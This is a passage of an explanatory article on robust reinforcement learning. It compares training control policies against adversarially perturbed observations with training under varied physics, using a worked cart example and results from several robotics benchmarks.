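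Guarding against reading errors can also protect the car on a wet road, but it makes the car stop too early on a dry one. Engineers could guard against reading errors of up to 14.3 metres by making the car brake at a measured distance of 28.7 metres. With an accurate reading, that car would also stop in time on the wet road. On a dry road, however, it would stop 14.3 metres short of the line with an accurate reading, and 28.7 metres short if the reading was 14.3 metres too low.

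### What a wrong reading can imitate

A simpler machine makes the limits exact. A cart has to stay on a mark on a straight track, and x is its distance from the mark in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other. In each step, the sensor reads x + e, where e is its error, and the controller commands a move of k times that reading back towards the mark. The wheels deliver b times the commanded move, and an outside push shifts the cart by w:

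x′ = x − b·k·(x + e) + w

Normally b is 1 and w is 0, so a sensor error e shifts the cart by −k·e, as a push of that size would. With k = 0.5 and errors of up to 20 centimetres, an observation adversary can imitate any push of up to 10 centimetres per step. It can also imitate wheels that deliver only 80 per cent of each move, because an error of −0.2x produces the same motion. This error stays within 20 centimetres as long as the cart is within 1 metre of the mark.

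The observation adversary can't reproduce larger pushes, and increasing ε doesn't always help. If the motor can move the cart at most 30 centimetres per step, no false reading can make a cart at its target position move half a metre in one step. A false reading also can't reproduce a sideways push, because the motor only drives the cart along the track.

A dynamics error can also send the cart farther and farther from the mark. Suppose k is 1 and the gear ratio is wrong, so the wheels move the cart 2.2 times as far as commanded. A cart that starts 10 centimetres from the mark overshoots by 12, then by 14.4, and after 20 steps it is almost 4 metres away. Sensor errors of at most ε can't cause this kind of failure when the gearing is correct and k is between 0 and 1, because the cart eventually ends up no more than ε from the mark.

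An observation adversary can stand in for some delays. In this cart, a reading that arrives one step late produces the same motion as a command that takes effect one step late, so a sensing error can imitate a delayed motor command exactly. That error equals the distance the cart moved in the last step, so a small ε is large enough only when the cart moves slowly.

An observation adversary can imitate a dynamics error in state s only if the error's distribution of next states equals T(· | s, π(z)) for some reading z within ε of s, or a random mixture of such distributions. This means the machine must be able to make the same movement with its normal dynamics, and a small misreading must be enough to make the policy command it. The two kinds of error can still look alike to the policy. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*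 that disturbed observations change the dynamics the policy perceives but not the true dynamics.

The remedies differ even where the imitation is exact. In the long run, a constant push w leaves the cart w/k from the mark, so increasing k reduces the error. A constant sensor error e leaves the cart e from the mark whatever k is. Independent sensor noise with standard deviation σ gives the cart's position a standard deviation of σ√(k/(2 − k)), which grows with k.

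| k | Offset from a constant push of 10 cm per step | Offset from a constant sensor error of 20 cm | Spread from sensor noise of 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 cm | 20 cm | 8 cm |
| 0.5 | 20 cm | 20 cm | 12 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |

Strong corrections reduce the effect of pushes but amplify the effect of random sensor noise. Some robust training methods penalize a policy for changing its action a lot between similar sensor readings. For the cart, this means lowering the gain k, which makes the cart more vulnerable to a steady push.

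### Observation training and physics training in one benchmark

Neural network policies are not linear, so experiments are needed to find out whether training against one source of error helps against another. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, put 17 robust methods and six standard ones into one library and tested them in simulation under 273 settings. For most tests, they trained each policy on the normal task with any disturbances its method adds, then froze the policy and changed the simulator. They used five training runs per method and 20 episodes per setting.

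Six of the robust methods learn by interacting with a simulator in the main comparison:

| Method | What it adds to training | Base algorithm | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | A learned adversary that changes observations within ε | PPO | About 5 million |
| ATLA-SA | The same, plus a penalty for changing the action between nearby observations, and a memory of 100 steps | PPO | About 5 million |
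| RSC | Rewritten experience that removes misleading correlations | SAC | 1 million |
| RARL (two versions) | An adversary that pushes the robot with limited force | PPO or TRPO | 2 million |
| DR-SAC | Random changes in gravity, body shape, friction or motor strength, depending on the task | SAC | 1 million |

Eight others learn from fixed recordings, and the remaining three appear only in tests on more complex robots. The 273 settings fall into three parts. The main comparison has 220, of which 212 change the physics, eight tamper with the robot's actions, and none change the observations. Another 44 isolate one source of error each, mostly with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The last nine apply several sources of error one at a time and then together.

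In the single-source tests, ATLA-SA did best among the simulator-trained methods when the observations or the actions changed. DR-SAC did best when the dynamics changed or the robot's actions were delayed. The dynamics changes included motors at 80 per cent of normal strength and 60-newton pushes on the torso. DR-SAC therefore handled errors somewhat outside its training, which on this robot had varied motor strength by only 10 per cent in either direction and had included no delays.

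This division fits the cart example. A wrong reading and a disturbed action both change the command the cart receives, so training against wrong readings can plausibly help against disturbed actions. Under the definitions used here, a change to an action after the policy has chosen it is a dynamics error, so ATLA-SA also did best against one kind of dynamics error.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of observation training, though. ATLA-SA trained for five times as many steps as DR-SAC and had a memory. The base algorithms also differ. SAC rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, and Nakanishi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this makes policies more tolerant of changed dynamics. Some of DR-SAC's lead may therefore come from SAC itself.

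Chen and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison on two robot tasks, a walking humanoid and an arm that opens a drawer, by giving five methods the same PPO base and the same amount of training interaction. But their version of ATLA also trained with varied physics, so the test can't isolate the observation adversary's effect. When the humanoid's actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, even the two policies with the highest task scores stayed up for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

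### What did the most damage

Chen and colleagues tested combinations of errors on ATLA-SA, the strongest method trained in a simulator, and RORL, the strongest trained on recordings. Both train against changed observations. In both tasks, dynamics changes lowered their scores more than any other single source of error did. On Hopper, delays of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) lowered the score by about two thirds, and dynamics changes lowered it by more. With all the sources of error active, both policies fell below half of their normal scores.

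This is the most direct evidence that a policy can withstand disturbed observations and still be fragile when the physics changes. But only one of the two tasks included observation errors: Pusher, in which a simulated arm moves an object to a goal. Those errors were small compared with the changes in physics. The noise had a standard deviation of one eighth of each reading's normal spread, while the masses of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values and the joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. Chen and colleagues took these ranges from earlier work on training robots under varied dynamics, and a robot in ordinary use would meet few of the extremes. The ranking of sources on Pusher could easily change with smaller physics changes or stronger noise.

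A vision-language-action model showed the opposite pattern. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model, π0.5, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms, then tested it under eight kinds of change. It kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but 33 per cent under the strongest blur.

Here too, the size of the error did not predict the harm. The blur altered the image by only 13 per cent, but it did more harm than the strongest brightness change, which altered the same frames about seven times as much and did almost none.

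The 95 per cent result under gravity is weaker evidence that the model can handle dynamics errors. The test measured how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, so the score might hardly change if a battery slipped out of the gripper. It also used only one fine-tuned model. Still, it makes sense that the two machines have different main weaknesses, because the Hopper policy receives 11 numbers describing its body and no images that could be blurred, while the two-armed robot works from three cameras.

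### How rankings change with the source of error

If robustness to sensing errors predicted robustness to dynamics errors, methods would rank in roughly the same order under both. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested three standard learning methods on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After 250 episodes, they changed either the observations or the dynamics and let the agent keep learning for another 150. In the observation test, everything in the agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions. In the dynamics test, the previously stationary obstacles started to move one cell at every step.

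| Method | Success before the change | After the observation change | After the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 96% | 44% | 80% |
| A2C | 81% | 56% | 59% |
| PPO | 73% | 76% | 46% |

PPO did best after the observation change and worst after the dynamics change, and DQN did the opposite, so the ranking reversed completely. With only three methods, this would happen by chance one time in six, and results varied widely between the five runs of each method. None of the three had robust training, either. The table gives reason not to assume that one kind of robustness implies the other, but it can't show how the two are related in general.

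An older result makes observation errors look far worse than dynamics errors. In Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues published in 2025, PPO controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Wibowo and colleagues give these scores for a policy that had trained without noise:

| Random noise added during the test | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | – |
| Observations, standard deviation 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
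| Observations, standard deviation 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| Actions, standard deviation 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions, standard deviation 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

Observations and actions have different units, so disturbances with equal standard deviations aren't necessarily equally strong. In the cart example, a sensor error is multiplied by k before it reaches the motor, but noise added after the policy is not, which may be one reason for the gap. A policy that reacts strongly to small differences in its readings turns modest sensor noise into large errors in its commands. The same sensor noise would do less harm to a policy that reacts more gently.

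Robustness to one kind of perception error doesn't always mean robustness to another, either. Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed results for simulated robot-hand tasks from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes. The method PIE-G lost about 30 per cent of its performance under a strong colour change and 81 per cent under a strong change of camera view. Another method, SGQN, lost 64 per cent under the colour change and 43 per cent under the view change. These losses are approximate because the researchers read the normal scores off published graphs.

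### Adversarial training and ordinary image changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found that training against an observation adversary can make a policy less robust even to other changes in its observations. She tested policies that play Atari games from the screen image. The changes she used were blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, and changes in brightness or perspective, none of which require knowledge of the policy.

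Shifting the Pong screen by two pixels along one axis and one along the other made the agent lose every game 21–0. Rotating it by 3 degrees was almost as harmful. By a standard measure of how different two images look to people, both altered the image less than a crafted attack that did about the same damage.

Such shifts generally lie outside a small norm bound. If a bright ball on a dark background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edges change by most of their range. The observation adversary that Chen and colleagues used to train a driving policy could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 levels.

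Korkmaz reports that policies with state-of-the-art adversarial training were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these natural changes. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*, describes the same pattern and adds that the adversarially trained policies generalized less well than standard ones. The follow-up is not independent confirmation, because Korkmaz produced both results.

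The benchmark by Chen and colleagues doesn't settle whether an observation adversary can stand in for dynamics errors. Policies trained against an observation adversary often did well, but most of them received lists of numbers instead of images, and the main comparison changed the physics but not the observations. Adversarial training could make an image-based policy worse at handling rotations and still make a walking robot better at handling weak motors.

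### Evidence that robustness carries over

The case for an observation adversary is stronger than the braking example suggests. In the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, the robust methods scored higher on average than the standard ones at every strength of disturbance. The average lead was 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task.

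Almost all the settings in that comparison change the physics. ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC don't train with altered physics, yet they beat their base algorithms by 5.5 points on average (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 8.3). Two methods that do train with altered physics gained 6.6 points (interval 3.8 to 9.6). The data can't show whether the two groups' gains differ. If training with altered observations were useless against dynamics errors, the first group should have gained much less.

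Extra training may explain part of the gain, because ATLA and ATLA-SA had about 5 million steps and plain PPO had 2 million. ATLA-SA's memory may also explain part of it. Schott and colleagues note that a policy with memory can detect changes in the dynamics because it can use the results of its recent actions. OpenAI's robot hand seems to have adapted to its block in the same way. A memory added to cope with false readings could therefore also help with a slippery floor, even if the adversary contributed little.

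Caution is a third possible explanation. Nakanishi and colleagues describe an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The wide one is better in fog, which blurs the agent's view. A policy that has learned to leave room for misreadings will also take the wide bridge on a clear day, and the extra room helps if the planks are slippery. The same applies to the car that brakes at 28.7 metres.

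However, training a policy to be cautious can lower its performance in normal conditions. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues on HalfCheetah, ordinary SAC scored 10,985 without any attack, while one of their robust versions scored 6,027, or 45 per cent less. Under the worst observation attack, the ordinary policy's score fell to about zero (−51) and the robust one's only to 4,647. On Hopper, the same kind of training did not reduce performance in normal conditions. These tests covered only attacks on observations, so they don't show how much protection against dynamics errors the policies gained in return for the lost performance.

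A better average score also doesn't extend a certificate beyond the transition model it assumes. If engineers prove that the car stops in time on a dry road despite reading errors of up to 0.5 metres, the proof leaves a margin of 0.5 metres. At 15 metres per second, that margin covers the extra stopping distance if friction drops to about 0.77, but not if it drops to 0.7.

A cleaner experiment would train three versions of one policy with the same base algorithm, memory and number of steps. One version would train against an observation adversary, one with varied physics, and one without disturbances. The experiment would then test all three under dynamics errors measured on a real robot. If the first version did nearly as well as the second, the adversary would be a reasonable substitute for varied physics on that robot, at least as a training method.

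### Changes that affect sensing and response together

An observation adversary can reproduce at most the observation side of a change such as rain, which can alter both the observation model and the transition model. Some of what Chen and colleagues call semantic shifts also affect both models. New lighting or a blurred lens mainly changes the camera image, while moving an object can also change what happens when the robot reaches for it. In the Pusher task, moving the goal by 25 centimetres lowered the score by about a quarter.

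Testing perception and dynamics separately can miss failures caused by the two together. In the earlier rain example, the car could stop when just its camera or just its brakes were worse, but it crashed when both were. A policy could therefore have a valid certificate of robustness to errors in its sensor readings and pass a separate test on slippery roads, yet still fail in the rain.

Testing both at once is better, but drawing the errors independently can understate how often they occur together. In the combined tests by Chen and colleagues, each disturbance has its own independent stream of random numbers. On a real road, poor visibility and poor grip tend to coincide. Suppose heavy rain affects one drive in 100 and always causes both. A simulator that draws each problem independently at the correct rate of one in 100 will produce both in only about one drive in 10,000, a hundredth of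 the real rate.

Two changes can also hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left in 70 per cent of runs, with a camera that shows the correct side. Later, the agent starts on the left in only 30 per cent of runs, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera still reports "left" in 70 per cent of runs, so checking its readings alone reveals neither change. The fault can show up once the agent moves, because the image then shifts the wrong way. An engineer who measured the true starting positions would notice both changes before the agent moved.

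Simulator tests could represent rain more faithfully if a single intensity setting determined the camera image, the detection range and the friction. Engineers would need recordings of visibility and friction from the same drives. Otherwise, they would have to guess how closely the two are linked, and a policy that passes under one guess may fail under another.
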